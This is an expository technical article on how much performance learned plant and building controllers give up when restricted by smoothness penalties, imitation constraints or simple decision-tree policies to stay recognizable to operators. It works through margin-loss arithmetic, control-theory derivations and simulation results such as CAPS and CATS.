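# The performance cost of keeping learned controllers recognizable to operators

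## What a recognizable controller gives up, and how the loss is measured

In refineries, chemical plants, factory heating networks and large buildings, computers read temperatures, pressures and flows, and adjust valves, pumps and burners in response. In most plants, engineers wrote the rules or equations behind those adjustments. A learned controller is trained instead, usually on recorded data or in a simulator, and can run a plant more cheaply than the controller it replaces. It also has to work alongside operators, who watch the plant from a control room and are responsible for what happens there. An operator who cannot follow the controller's moves may switch it off.

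A recognizable controller acts in ways familiar enough for an experienced operator to follow and anticipate. To build one, designers smooth the controller's actions, keep it close to past operation, or replace a neural network with a short set of rules. Each method restricts what the controller can do and may exclude the best course of action. When the resulting loss is expressed as a fraction, its apparent size depends a good deal on the denominator.

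### The layers of plant control

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) divides plant control into layers that run at different speeds. The fastest is the regulatory layer, made up mostly of PID (proportional–integral–derivative) loops. A PID loop compares one measurement with its target, the setpoint, and moves one valve based on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Above it, a supervisory layer coordinates many loops by changing their setpoints. Some plants add a third layer that computes economic targets from prices, but most leave that job to people or to the supervisory layer. Skogestad's rule of thumb is to make each layer 4 to 10 times slower than the one below, so that the lower layer settles before the upper one moves again. NTNU's lecture slides *Supervisory control* list the operator as an alternative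 to software in the supervisory layer and note that manual control is still common.

In refining and petrochemicals the usual supervisory tool is model predictive control (MPC). At each step MPC uses a model of the process to work out a sequence of future moves, applies the first one, takes fresh measurements and solves the problem again; *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) calls this a moving horizon. Skogestad gives the typical cost that MPC minimizes as a sum over the coming steps k:

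J = Σ [ (y_k − y_s,k)ᵀ Q (y_k − y_s,k) + Δu_kᵀ R Δu_k ]

Here y_k is the vector of process outputs, y_s,k their setpoints, and Δu_k the change in the control inputs. The weight Q penalizes deviations from the setpoints, and R penalizes any change in the inputs.

A learned controller normally occupies the same supervisory slot. It consists of a policy, a rule that maps measurements to control inputs. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, use "policy" and "feedback controller" interchangeably. The most common way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning, which Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe as a set of learning rules that approach an optimal policy through sampling. A program tries control inputs, records the resulting penalties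 and adjusts the policy to reduce their total, without needing a complete set of equations for the process. MPC optimizes while the plant runs, whereas nearly all of a learned policy's optimization happens beforehand, and in service it only evaluates a function. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, list this among the method's attractions, but they found few tests on physical systems.

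One exception is a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, with two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and heat storage. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy that overwrites the supervisory decisions of an older rule-based program, while local control of pumps and valves continues. If the temperature in the buffer tank leaves its limits, the old rules take over. Those rules are the baseline controller here, which is whatever runs the plant when the advanced controller is off. Elsewhere the baseline may be a set of PID loops or a person working by hand.

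Because the control system is layered, the operator can type in a different setpoint (an override), tighten the limits within which the controller works, or turn the supervisory layer off. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues point out in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* that industry puts MPC above the PID loops partly to leave operators this freedom.

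### Why an optimizer's moves look strange

An MPC can be hard for operators to follow partly because it handles so many variables. Elnawawi and colleagues report that the MPC on one cracking unit at the Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia handles 44 manipulated and feedforward variables and 64 controlled ones. MPC also tends to run a plant closer to its limits than people do. Industrial MPC packages usually contain a linear program that picks the most profitable steady state. Because its objective is linear, the solution always lies on the boundary of the permitted region, typically at a corner where several limits meet. People find it very hard to run a plant against five or ten limits at once, so they keep a wider safety margin. The optimizer therefore runs the plant under conditions its operators have seldom seen.

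The direction of a move can also surprise operators. Elnawawi and colleagues illustrate this with a two-input toy problem in which tightening one limit moves the optimum to a different corner and changes the sign of the optimal move for one input. In a real plant, that could mean cutting feed or using more steam. The arithmetic is correct, but an operator looking at a table of a hundred variables has little chance of reconstructing it. In *Switching off*, Boder draws on long experience as a control consultant and mentions operators who dislike the combination of moves a controller makes to relieve a constraint, even where the controller may be right and the remedy is training.

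Learned policies are even less bound by customary practice. In Darmstadt, the policy kept the heat storage permanently active, often switched it between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues call this fundamentally different from the rule-based strategy and suggest that it may reduce operator acceptance. The policy steadied the system by adding thermal inertia, but it failed to exploit swings in electricity prices, which they attribute to missing forecasts, the weighting of the reward and too little weight on the future. Operators may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar action is an improvement or a fault.

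### Three ways to restrict a controller

A smoothness penalty is a training term that penalizes the policy for changing its action quickly or reacting strongly to small changes in its inputs. For heating and ventilation in buildings, *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) subtracts from the reward a term that grows with the change in each action since the previous step, in order to reduce wear on valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment. One version of the term grows in proportion to the change, while the other grows with its logarithm and so penalizes an occasional large adjustment less heavily. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also concerned with buildings, squares the change instead, so that the reward r becomes r − λ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖², where a_t is the action at time t and λ sets the strength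 of the penalty. *DAMPER* (2026) uses a slightly different quantity, the squared difference between the actions a policy would take in two consecutive states.

With equal weights, the squared penalty has the same form as the R term in the MPC cost, which process engineers call move suppression. Raising R is one way to detune an MPC, which means making it act more gently than its best nominal performance requires. Control Global's *Model Predictive Control*, a trade interview, lists move suppression and the time constant of the reference trajectory among the settings that stop an MPC from driving the loops beneath it faster than they can respond. Detuned MPC is the older industrial counterpart of the smoothness penalty, and it has a known economic drawback because a plant that varies more has to run further from its profitable limits.

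An imitation constraint instead limits how far the policy can depart from recorded or established operation. It suits offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on a plant's historical data and cannot test actions. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% from offline reinforcement learning in a production data center. The usual reason for staying close to the data is safety, and familiarity is a by-product. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), which studies a polymerization reactor, warns that offline-trained controllers may act unsafely in conditions that the records barely cover. According to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), data centers under routine rule-based control visit only a small range of states and actions. If nobody ever ran the chilled water two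 degrees warmer, the records contain no evidence that doing so would save money, and a policy that must stay close to those records will not try it.

The remaining restriction limits the policy class, the family of functions from which the designer picks the policy. The most popular choice is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests on measurements that ends in an action. Designers often get one by distillation: they train a neural network, the teacher, and then fit a simpler student to the teacher's actions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) does this for a simulated heat pump. The teacher took as input the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lower comfort limit, and selected one of five power levels. The students had between 3 and 31 decision nodes. Designers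 can also restrict the policy class without distillation. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) keeps a neural network but lets it output only the parameters of an operating recipe or of PID controllers, which chemical engineers know how to read.

Real projects mix these. The Darmstadt team built the policy's set of actions from the old rules, allowing each heat source only "off" and two preset temperatures, and forced the heat and power units to run for at least three hours at a time. This made operation more stable, but Lademann and colleagues acknowledge that the coarser set of actions also reduced the potential for optimization.

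### Margin loss

Reinforcement learning papers usually report return, the total reward that a policy collects in an evaluation run. The natural way to express the cost of a restriction is then the percentage by which return falls. For a plant owner this is the wrong percentage. The owner already has a baseline controller, and the only value at stake is what the unrestricted controller would add to it, the optimization margin. Margin loss is the share of that margin which the restriction gives up:

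margin loss = (value of unrestricted controller − value of restricted controller) / (value of unrestricted controller − value of baseline controller)

In an invented example, an unrestricted controller scores 100, a smoothed version scores 97 and the existing baseline scores 90. Smoothing reduces the return by only 3%, but it removes 3 of the 10 points gained over the baseline, so the margin loss is 30%. The same 3-point drop would be a margin loss of 6% with a baseline of 50, and 75% with a baseline of 96. If a paper compares a smoothed policy only with its unsmoothed version, readers don't have the baseline score they need to tell these cases apart.

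The percentage fall in return is also unreliable because the zero of a reward scale is often arbitrary. Adding 900 points to every score in the example shrinks the fall from 3% to 0.3%, although no controller behaves differently. The margin loss stays at 30% because the constant cancels. The summed rewards in the Darmstadt simulation were negative (−1839 for the rules and −1345 for the learned policy), so a percentage fall would be hard to interpret there. The value also has to exclude the restriction's own penalty term. Otherwise, part of a smooth policy's score comes from being smooth, and the loss looks smaller than it is.

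Studies that give all three numbers can still mislead. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural policy to reroute power through a small simulated grid and distilled it into a tree. Mean reward was 4529.9 for the teacher, 5584.0 for the tree and 1821.5 for an agent that never acts. The margin loss is therefore −39%, meaning the restricted controller did better. Dmitruka and Freivalds plausibly attribute this to the teacher's training, which had only partly converged and left its policy somewhat random, whereas the tree always gives the same answer to the same input. So the "unrestricted" value was not the best that a neural policy could reach, and the result does not show that a controller can be simplified without losing performance. A grid control room would also presumably do better than an agent that never acts,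 and a weak baseline widens the margin and makes any given loss look small.

Often only the ranking is available. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), the learned controller beats a tree that approximates it, and the tree beats the policy already in use. The margin loss is therefore between 0 and 100%, which is enough to say that the tree would be worth installing.

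### Simulated return, plant savings and operators' behaviour

Most of the evidence is return in simulation, which is the easiest thing to measure. It can differ greatly from the money spent or energy used in a working plant, as it did in Darmstadt. Over 90 simulated days, the learned policy cut operating cost from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three days in the real network, it cost 8.6 cents against 8.3 for the rules, and the supply temperature fell short of its target by 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1 under the rules. Three days from differing starting conditions is weak evidence, but taken at face value, the optimization margin had vanished, so margin loss could not be meaningfully measured. Field trials that meter energy directly are more informative for this reason. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two, on the cooling systems of commercial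 buildings, but notes that they fall short of a broad, lasting rollout.

Operators' behavior is a third quantity, and it can't be inferred from either of the others. Direct evidence would be a log of overrides, narrowed limits and hours switched off, or a test in which operators watch the controller and try to predict its next action. Lademann and colleagues scored cost, security of supply, efficiency, wear and emissions. They did not measure operator acceptance, so their remark about it is a reasonable conjecture.

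Researchers mostly use smoothness, closeness to past practice, or small size as proxies for recognizability. Van Puyvelde and colleagues explicitly assume that a tree with fewer nodes is easier to interpret, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) also uses smaller size as its proxy. These measures are sensible, but a policy can score well on any of them and still confuse an operator. A heat and power unit that never starts has perfectly smooth output, but an operator used to the old rules in Darmstadt would still ask why it was idle. Closeness to past practice is usually an average, so a policy that copies the operators for 99 hours out of 100 scores very well, even if it departs from them during an emergency in the remaining hour.

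Size is perhaps the weakest of the three. The power-grid tree has 100 leaves and picks the teacher's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, but it relies mainly on which line connects to which busbar, whereas the teacher relied on how heavily the lines were loaded. Dmitruka and Freivalds argue that operators think about switching in terms of connections and may find the tree easier to audit. They may well be right, though they did not test this with operators. The node count has no bearing on the question, because a tree of the same size that split on obscure combinations of load readings would look just as simple.

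## What theory says each restriction must cost

A restriction shrinks the set of policies a designer can choose from, and the best policy in the smaller set cannot outperform the best in the larger one. A restriction can therefore lower the best value attainable on the real plant or leave it unchanged, but it cannot raise it. Similarly, the policy that maximizes reward minus a smoothness penalty cannot earn more reward, before the penalty is subtracted, than the policy that maximizes reward alone. Value here does not yet account for hours when the controller is switched off.

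Restricted policies still outscore unrestricted ones in some experiments. The power-grid tree scored higher than its neural teacher, and *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothed policies outscored unsmoothed ones in simulated control tasks. These results don't contradict the rule that the best restricted policy can't outscore the best unrestricted one, because experiments compare the policies that training produced, which can fall well short of the best in their class.

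### Splitting a measured gap

Suppose a designer trains a neural network and a short decision tree in the same simulator and then runs both on the plant. Within each class three policies matter: the one that is best on the plant, the one that is best in the simulator, and the one that training returned. Now score all of them on the plant. Any drop from the plant's best policy to the simulator's best comes from errors in the simulator. Any further drop to the trained policy comes from training that failed to find what it was looking for. The class gap is the difference between the two classes' best policies on the plant, and it measures what the restricted class cannot express. Adding up:

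measured gap = class gap + difference in training shortfall + difference in model-error shortfall

Each difference is the restricted policy's shortfall minus the unrestricted policy's. The class gap is never negative, but the other two terms can have either sign, as these invented scores show:

| | Neural network | Short tree |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible on the plant | 104 | 102 |
| Lost to simulator errors | 4 | 1 |
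| Lost to incomplete training | 5 | 1 |
| Measured score | 95 | 100 |

The tree outperforms the network by 5 points despite its class gap of 2 points, because incomplete training and simulator errors reduced the network's performance more.

The restricted policy should lose less performance to simulator errors, because a smooth policy, or one held near past operation, has less room than a flexible one to exploit places where the simulator overestimates performance. Most studies cannot detect this advantage because they score policies in the simulator used to train them, which sets the model-error term to zero. To that extent, simulation overstates how much performance a restriction would lose in a real plant. Training shortfall is harder to predict, since some restricted classes are easier to search than neural networks and some are much harder.

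### Smoothness

For smoothness, a one-variable example gives the class gap exactly. Let y be a temperature, measured as its distance from target. At each step the controller shifts a valve by u, the shift stays in place, and a random disturbance w with mean zero and variance 1 also pushes the temperature:

y(t+1) = y(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The controller uses the rule u = −k y. With k = 1 it tries to cancel the whole deviation at once, and with k = 0.2 it removes a fifth of the deviation at each step. Substituting the rule gives y(t+1) = (1 − k) y(t) + w(t). In steady operation the variance of y is the same from one step to the next, and w(t) is independent of y(t), so

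Var(y) = (1 − k)² Var(y) + 1, and hence Var(y) = 1 / (k(2 − k))

Since u = −ky, its variance is k² Var(y) = k/(2 − k). Gentler control makes the moves smaller, but the temperature varies more.

Temperature fluctuations cost money when the most profitable temperature lies at a limit. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (2014) defines back-off as the distance between the actual steady operating point and the one that would be optimal without disturbances. How much back-off a plant needs depends on how often it may cross the limit. Xu, Huang and Tamayo (2006), in *Assessment of Economic Performance of Model Predictive Control Through Variance/Constraint Tuning*, suggest 5% of the time as a reasonable allowance. If the temperature follows a Gaussian distribution and only the upper limit matters, the average must then be 1.645 standard deviations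 below the limit. At a hypothetical €1,000 a day per unit of back-off, each unit of standard deviation would cost €1,645 a day.

| k | Standard deviation of output | Standard deviation of moves | Back-off | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.645 | €1,645 |
| 0.5 | 1.155 | 0.577 | 1.90 | €1,900 |
| 0.2 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 2.74 | €2,740 |

Halving k to 0.5 shrinks the typical move by 42% and costs about €255 a day. Lowering k further to 0.2 removes only about three fifths as much movement as the first step did, but costs another €840 a day. To convert these costs to margin loss, suppose operators working by hand keep a back-off of 4 units. The optimization margin is then 4 − 1.645 = 2.355 units, and the margin loss is 11% at k = 0.5 and 47% at k = 0.2.

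A small amount of smoothing reduces the moves much more than it increases the output's variation. If k = 1 − ε, the output variance is 1/(1 − ε²), or roughly 1 + ε², and the move variance is (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), or roughly 1 − 2ε. The reduction in move variance is therefore proportional to ε, and the increase in output variance only to ε². With k = 0.9, the moves shrink by nearly 10%, the output's standard deviation grows by 0.5%, and the cost rises by about €8 a day. Luceno and Box (1994), in *Discrete Proportional-Integral Control with Constrained Adjustment*, describe the same pattern for feedback control more broadly, with very large cuts in the variance of the adjustments for minor increases in output variance. Heavy smoothing increases the output's variation much more. The product of the two standard deviations is exactly 1/(2 − k), which approaches one half as k shrinks, so each further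 halving of the moves roughly doubles the output's standard deviation.

For any weight λ on the moves, the k that minimizes Var(y) + λ Var(u) satisfies λ = (1 − k)/k², so k = 0.5 is optimal at λ = 2 and k = 0.2 at λ = 20. By standard control theory, no other controller, linear or not, has a lower total in this example, so a neural network could not hold the temperature any closer with moves of the same variance.

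Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control extends the calculation to any linear process with Gaussian disturbances and a quadratic cost. An engineer solves the problem for many values of λ and plots output variance against input variance. The curve shows the least output variance achievable at each level of input variance, so every linear controller lies on or above it, according to *LQG Benchmark for Performance Assessment*, a software manual from the University of Alberta Computer Process Control Group. According to *Example of Exact Trade-Offs in Linear Controller Design*, LQG is one of very few cases whose exact trade-off can be found analytically, though computers can often find others numerically.

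Existing controllers often lie above the curve, in which case a replacement can be both smoother and better at control. In *LQG benchmarking for Economic Control Performance*, Zhao, Su and colleagues (2008) simulated a loop under a conventional proportional–integral controller, with standard deviations of 2.21 for the output and 0.63 for the input. Their method selected a point on the curve where both were lower, at 1.96 and 0.47. In simulation, an LQG controller achieved 4.86 of the predicted 5.11 units of economic gain. A plant that replaces a badly tuned loop with a smooth, well-designed one may therefore lose no performance relative to its baseline, even though the smooth controller still performs somewhat worse than an unrestricted one.

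Errors in the model can also reverse the ranking in the toy plant. Suppose the valve acts 1.5 times as strongly as the designer believes. The deviation left after each correction is then (1 − 1.5k) y. At k = 1 the controller overshoots every time, and the output's standard deviation is 1.155, compared with 1.033 at k = 0.5. If the valve acts twice as strongly as believed, the k = 1 controller becomes unstable, while the k = 0.5 controller cancels each deviation exactly. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that minimum variance control, the k = 1 extreme, requires excessive action and is not robust. The table therefore shows the performance lost to smoothness when the designer's model is perfect, and an engineer who detunes a controller may simply be allowing for an imperfect model.

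Real plants also differ from the example in having delays, disturbances that are not independent Gaussian draws, and many variables. Having many variables can reduce the loss from smoothing. Xu and colleagues describe moving variation from a variable that affects profit to one that only has to stay within limits. Both Xu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues allow two standard deviations for outputs instead of 1.645, which would raise every back-off in the table by 22%.

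Tighter control earns money only once somebody moves the setpoint to bring the average closer to the limit. If operators keep a 4-unit cushion whatever the controller does, all three rows of the table are worth the same. Estimates of savings from working plants usually use this conversion from variance to back-off, so they assume that the setpoint moves.

### Staying close to past operation

An imitation constraint needs a measure of distance between policies, and the usual one is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let Q(a) be the probability with which past practice chose action a in some situation, and P(a) the probability under the new policy. Then

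KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the policies match and infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that never occurred in past practice.

Take a single decision. Let V(a) be the value of action a, and suppose that under past practice these values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. How much can a new policy gain on average if its divergence from past practice may not exceed e nats? Consider a tilted version of past practice that favors valuable actions, with probabilities proportional to Q(a) exp(λ(V(a) − μ)) for some positive λ. For Gaussian values the normalizing constant is exp(λ²s²/2). Writing out the logarithms gives

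KL(P‖Q) = KL(P‖tilted) + λ × gain − λ²s²/2

The divergence from the tilted policy cannot be negative, and KL(P‖Q) is at most e, so the gain is at most e/λ + λs²/2. This holds for every positive λ. The tightest limit comes from λ = √(2e)/s:

gain ≤ s√(2e)

The tilted policy with that λ reaches the limit exactly, so no tighter limit exists under these assumptions.

| Budget e (nats) | Largest average gain | Where the new average falls among past decisions |
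|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 s | 67th percentile |
| 0.5 | 1.00 s | 84th percentile |
| 2 | 2.00 s | 98th percentile |

The first small departure from operators' habits brings the largest gain, and after that, doubling the gain requires four times the divergence from those habits. Suppose software draws four actions from the range operators normally use and applies the best one, so that it never does anything an operator would not have done. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that picking the best of n samples produces a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 0.64 for four. The maximum gain at that divergence is 1.13 standard deviations, and the best of four Gaussian draws averages 1.03, so this simple rule achieves most of the possible gain.

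If the best available action is worth 3 s more than average practice, a policy with a budget of 0.5 nats loses at least two thirds of the optimization margin, and one with a budget of 2 nats loses at least one third. A badly trained policy will lose more than these minimums.

The quantity s matters as much as e. It measures how much the value of past decisions varied in the same situation. Where operators followed one fixed rule, s is close to zero, and even a large budget allows almost no improvement. A constrained policy can improve much more where different shifts ran the plant in different ways. This explains the problem of narrow data-center records described earlier.

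Mroueh studies language models, where past practice is the model's behavior before further training, but the same mathematics applies to controllers. The square-root limit holds whenever extreme values are no more common than under a Gaussian. If they are somewhat more common, the limit gains an extra term proportional to the divergence. Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed the square-root limit, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) starts from the same limit.

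The limit disappears when outcomes are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then achieve any average gain at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The policy gives outcomes worth more than a large amount t a total probability of c/t. These outcomes add about c to the average however large t is, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. No plant can earn unlimited profit, so the theorem does not apply literally. But the same argument works for losses, which is more worrying for an operator. If past practice had a small chance of very expensive accidents, a policy could stay extremely close to it on average and still be far worse, by making those accidents slightly more likely. A low divergence is therefore weak evidence of safety where a few rare events account for most of the losses.

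Plant decisions also come in sequences, and each one changes the conditions for the next. The divergence between two policies over a whole sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. This is the chain rule, which *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies to generated text. A policy that diverges from past practice by 0.01 nats at every hourly decision diverges by 1.68 nats over a week. If weekly total value under past practice is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation S, the weekly gain is at most 1.83 S.

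The possible gain depends on how the values of different hours are related. If they are independent, the limit is 0.14 s per hour, the same as for isolated decisions. If good and bad hours come in long runs, as they do when a store of hot water stays too cool for days, S is larger and so is the possible gain. Small, steady departures can then move the plant far from where its operators used to keep it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that the average divergence between two policies limits how far the distribution of visited states can shift, but a limit on averages does not rule out a single unfamiliar afternoon, which an operator may care about.

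All of this assumes that the designer knows the true value of each action. Usually the designer has only an estimate from a simulator or a model fitted to records, and the estimate becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the data. Mroueh shows that such overestimation reduces the true gain. Suppose, for illustration, that the model overstates the gain by 0.5 s for each nat of divergence. A policy that appears s√(2e) better than past practice is then only s(√(2e) − e/2) better. The true gain peaks at s with a budget of 2 nats and falls to zero at 8 nats. Beyond that, the policy does worse than the operators it learned from, even as its estimated score keeps rising. In these conditions, an imitation constraint raises the value the plant actually gets, and removing it to recover the lost margin would lose money.

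### Simple policy classes

No comparable formula exists for decision trees and short rule sets, because their class gap depends on the shape of the best policy. The gap is small in the temperature example. One three-leaf tree does nothing while the temperature is within 0.7 of target, and otherwise shifts the valve by 1.4 in the direction that brings the temperature back. If we treat y as approximately Gaussian, the output has a standard deviation of about 1.11 and the back-off is about 1.83. This tree costs around €180 a day more than the unrestricted controller, or 8% of the margin. Another three-leaf tree might do slightly better, so 8% is an upper limit on the class gap.

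The tree loses less performance than halving k does, and many operators would recognize it as what they do by hand. But its typical move is as large as the unrestricted controller's, so a policy can be simple without being smooth. Keeping a policy simple also sacrifices more performance as the number of variables grows. A tree that divides each of four measurements into three bands needs 81 leaves if the right action depends on every combination.

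Even when a class contains an excellent policy, training may not find it. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, explain why this is a particular problem for trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. They analyze a method from 2021 in which the learner can either act on the plant or ask a question about a measurement, such as "is x at most 1?". Each answer narrows the measurement's possible range, and acting on the plant restores the full range. A series of questions followed by an action on the plant traces a path from the root of a tree to a leaf. A small reward or penalty for each question controls how large the tree grows.

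For the result to be a tree, the policy may use only the answers it has collected since its last action on the plant. If it could see the measurements directly, it would not need to query them. Kohler and colleagues show that this restriction makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The policy must also be deterministic and have no memory of earlier steps. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard even when the designer knows the process perfectly, so no known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

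Ordinary learning algorithms estimate how good each action is in each situation and improve these estimates one at a time. This causes trouble when measurements are hidden, because the value of an action after a given set of answers then depends on which plant states usually produce those answers, and that depends on the rest of the policy. Improving one branch of the tree therefore changes the values on all the others. Sometimes the best memoryless policy is a random one, which is useless to someone who wants a readable tree.

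Kohler and colleagues deliberately kept their experiments tiny. In a grid of four cells, the tree "if x is at most 1 go right, otherwise go down" is optimal, so the class gap is zero. Across a wide range of settings, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, found that tree in 3% of runs. It found an optimal policy in 50% of runs when it had access to the full state and did not have to produce a tree. In a broader set of runs, the most common result was a tree with no questions, which repeats one action forever. Versions of the algorithms with access to the hidden state during training did better but still failed often. The same algorithms consistently found the best tree in tasks built so that hiding the measurements made no difference, which supports the researchers' diagnosis.

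Another experiment used CartPole, a benchmark where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart for a maximum score of 200. Trees could be at most two questions deep. One tree distilled from a neural network scored 200, so this class contains a perfect policy. Trees trained directly with reinforcement learning averaged 139 with one algorithm's best settings and 53 with another's. The entire shortfall came from training, but someone who saw only the 139 might report that readable trees reduce the return by 30%.

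Distillation avoids the hidden-state problem because the teacher sees every measurement and the tree only has to copy its actions. But it rewards the tree for matching the teacher rather than for performing well on the plant, which creates a training shortfall of its own. On the four-cell grid, several policies are equally good, but some use three different actions, and a tree with one split cannot copy those because it has only two leaves. Whether distillation found the optimal tree therefore depended on how the teacher chose between equally good actions.

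A poor score for a simple policy is thus weak evidence that simple policies must perform poorly, and a designer should try several training methods before concluding that the policy class is the problem. The class gap is at most the difference between the score of the best unrestricted policy and that of the best tree found by any method. The best unrestricted score is 200 in CartPole, but it is unknown for a refinery or a heating network, so engineers there can only compare the tree with the best controller built so far.

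## Simulation experiments on smoothness penalties

Neural policies trained by reinforcement learning tend to jitter. A simulated robot may reverse its motor commands many times a second without walking any better, and on a physical robot the same commands waste power and wear out the joints. Roboticists have tried many ways to smooth learned policies, and they usually report return alongside a measure of smoothness. Their experiments can therefore test the prediction from control theory that light smoothing barely reduces return and heavy smoothing reduces it a lot.

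### How the penalties work

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the policy network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that falls as expected reward rises. The building studies described earlier subtract a smoothness penalty from the reward, while *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) adds one to the loss. The policy learns about reward only through imperfect estimates, but the program can calculate exactly how much the network's actions differ. Ahn and colleagues cite reports that penalties in the reward can even increase jitter when rewards are rare.

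A temporal penalty compares successive states. Let μ(s) be the action that the network chooses in state s. The program takes pairs of consecutive states from its recorded experience and adds to the loss

λ × average of ‖μ(s_{t+1}) − μ(s_t)‖²

Each adjustment then moves the two actions slightly closer together, while the rest of the loss moves them towards higher reward. The coefficient λ sets the relative weight of these two effects.

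A spatial penalty compares the policy's actions in similar states, which need not be consecutive. The program copies a recorded state, adds a little random noise to each measurement, and penalizes the difference between the actions for the original and the copy. The resulting policy barely reacts when a thermometer reading fluctuates by a tenth of a degree.

Designers can also limit the policy's Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which

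‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖ ≤ K ‖s − s′‖

holds for every pair of states. In the temperature example, where u = −k y, K is simply k. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) describes how to build the limit into the network: no layer enlarges the difference between two inputs, and scaling factors then set the overall limit. LipsNet++, a method from 2025, instead penalizes the network's Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each output reacts to each input. A single limit has to hold everywhere, though, and it can exclude the best policy, as Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, point out. A plant controller, for example, may need to react gently most of the time and sharply near a pressure limit.

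To measure the result, most of these studies use a smoothness score that Mysore and colleagues introduced. A Fourier transform splits the record of actions into n waves, where wave i has frequency f_i and amplitude M_i. With a sampling rate of f_s, the score is

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σ M_i f_i

Lower scores mean smoother actions. Because the formula multiplies amplitude by frequency, a swing of amplitude 10 that repeats every 100 steps scores the same as a flutter of amplitude 0.2 that reverses at every step. An operator would notice the swing but might never see the flutter. Mysore and colleagues warn against comparing scores between different tasks.

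### CAPS

Mysore and colleagues proposed CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which combines a temporal and a spatial penalty and is the starting point for most later methods. They first tried it on a toy problem in which the best action is to close the observed gap to a target. Policies trained without smoothing learned to push almost as hard as possible in either direction, so they oscillated around the target. Policies trained with CAPS came much closer to the ideal rule. Smoothing made control better as well as gentler here because it corrected a training failure.

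Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS with four training algorithms on four standard simulated benchmark tasks, training 11 policies for each combination. CAPS improved the smoothness score in all 16 cases. Mean reward rose with all four algorithms on Ant, a four-legged walking robot, but fell with three of the four on Pendulum, where smoother policies took longer to reach the goal.

The CAPS policies also flew a quadrotor drone, whose controller has to match the rotation rates that a pilot requests. Their average error was 9.3 degrees per second, compared with 5.2 for the best earlier neural controller and 5.0 for a conventional PID controller. The drone drew an average of 4.9 amps with CAPS and 22.9 with the earlier neural controller. The larger error was acceptable for flight, but a plant owner who earns money from precise tracking might judge the trade differently.

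### CATS

The CATS method, from Ahn and colleagues, drops the spatial penalty and raises the temporal one gradually. After k of K training steps the coefficient is λk/K, so it rises from zero to λ over the course of training. They compared CATS with LipsNet++, CAPS and three methods related to CAPS (L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP). The five tasks were Pendulum, a lunar lander and three walking robots (Ant, Hopper and Walker). They used two common training algorithms, PPO and SAC, and trained each combination ten times from different random starting points.

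CATS cut the smoothness score by 63.2% on average compared with unsmoothed training, and it did not reduce mean return in any of the ten combinations of task and algorithm. On the walking robots, every other method reduced mean return in at least one case. Each cell below gives mean return, then smoothness score.

| | No smoothing | CATS | LipsNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO Ant | 1411 / 1.46 | 2973 / 0.13 | 2297 / 0.27 |
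| PPO Hopper | 2658 / 1.16 | 3002 / 0.22 | 1878 / 0.54 |
| PPO Walker | 3510 / 1.68 | 4071 / 0.41 | 2344 / 0.99 |
| SAC Ant | 3656 / 2.29 | 4251 / 0.56 | 4283 / 2.26 |
| SAC Hopper | 2656 / 1.51 | 3046 / 0.26 | 2570 / 0.89 |
| SAC Walker | 4189 / 1.27 | 4714 / 0.42 | 4419 / 1.09 |

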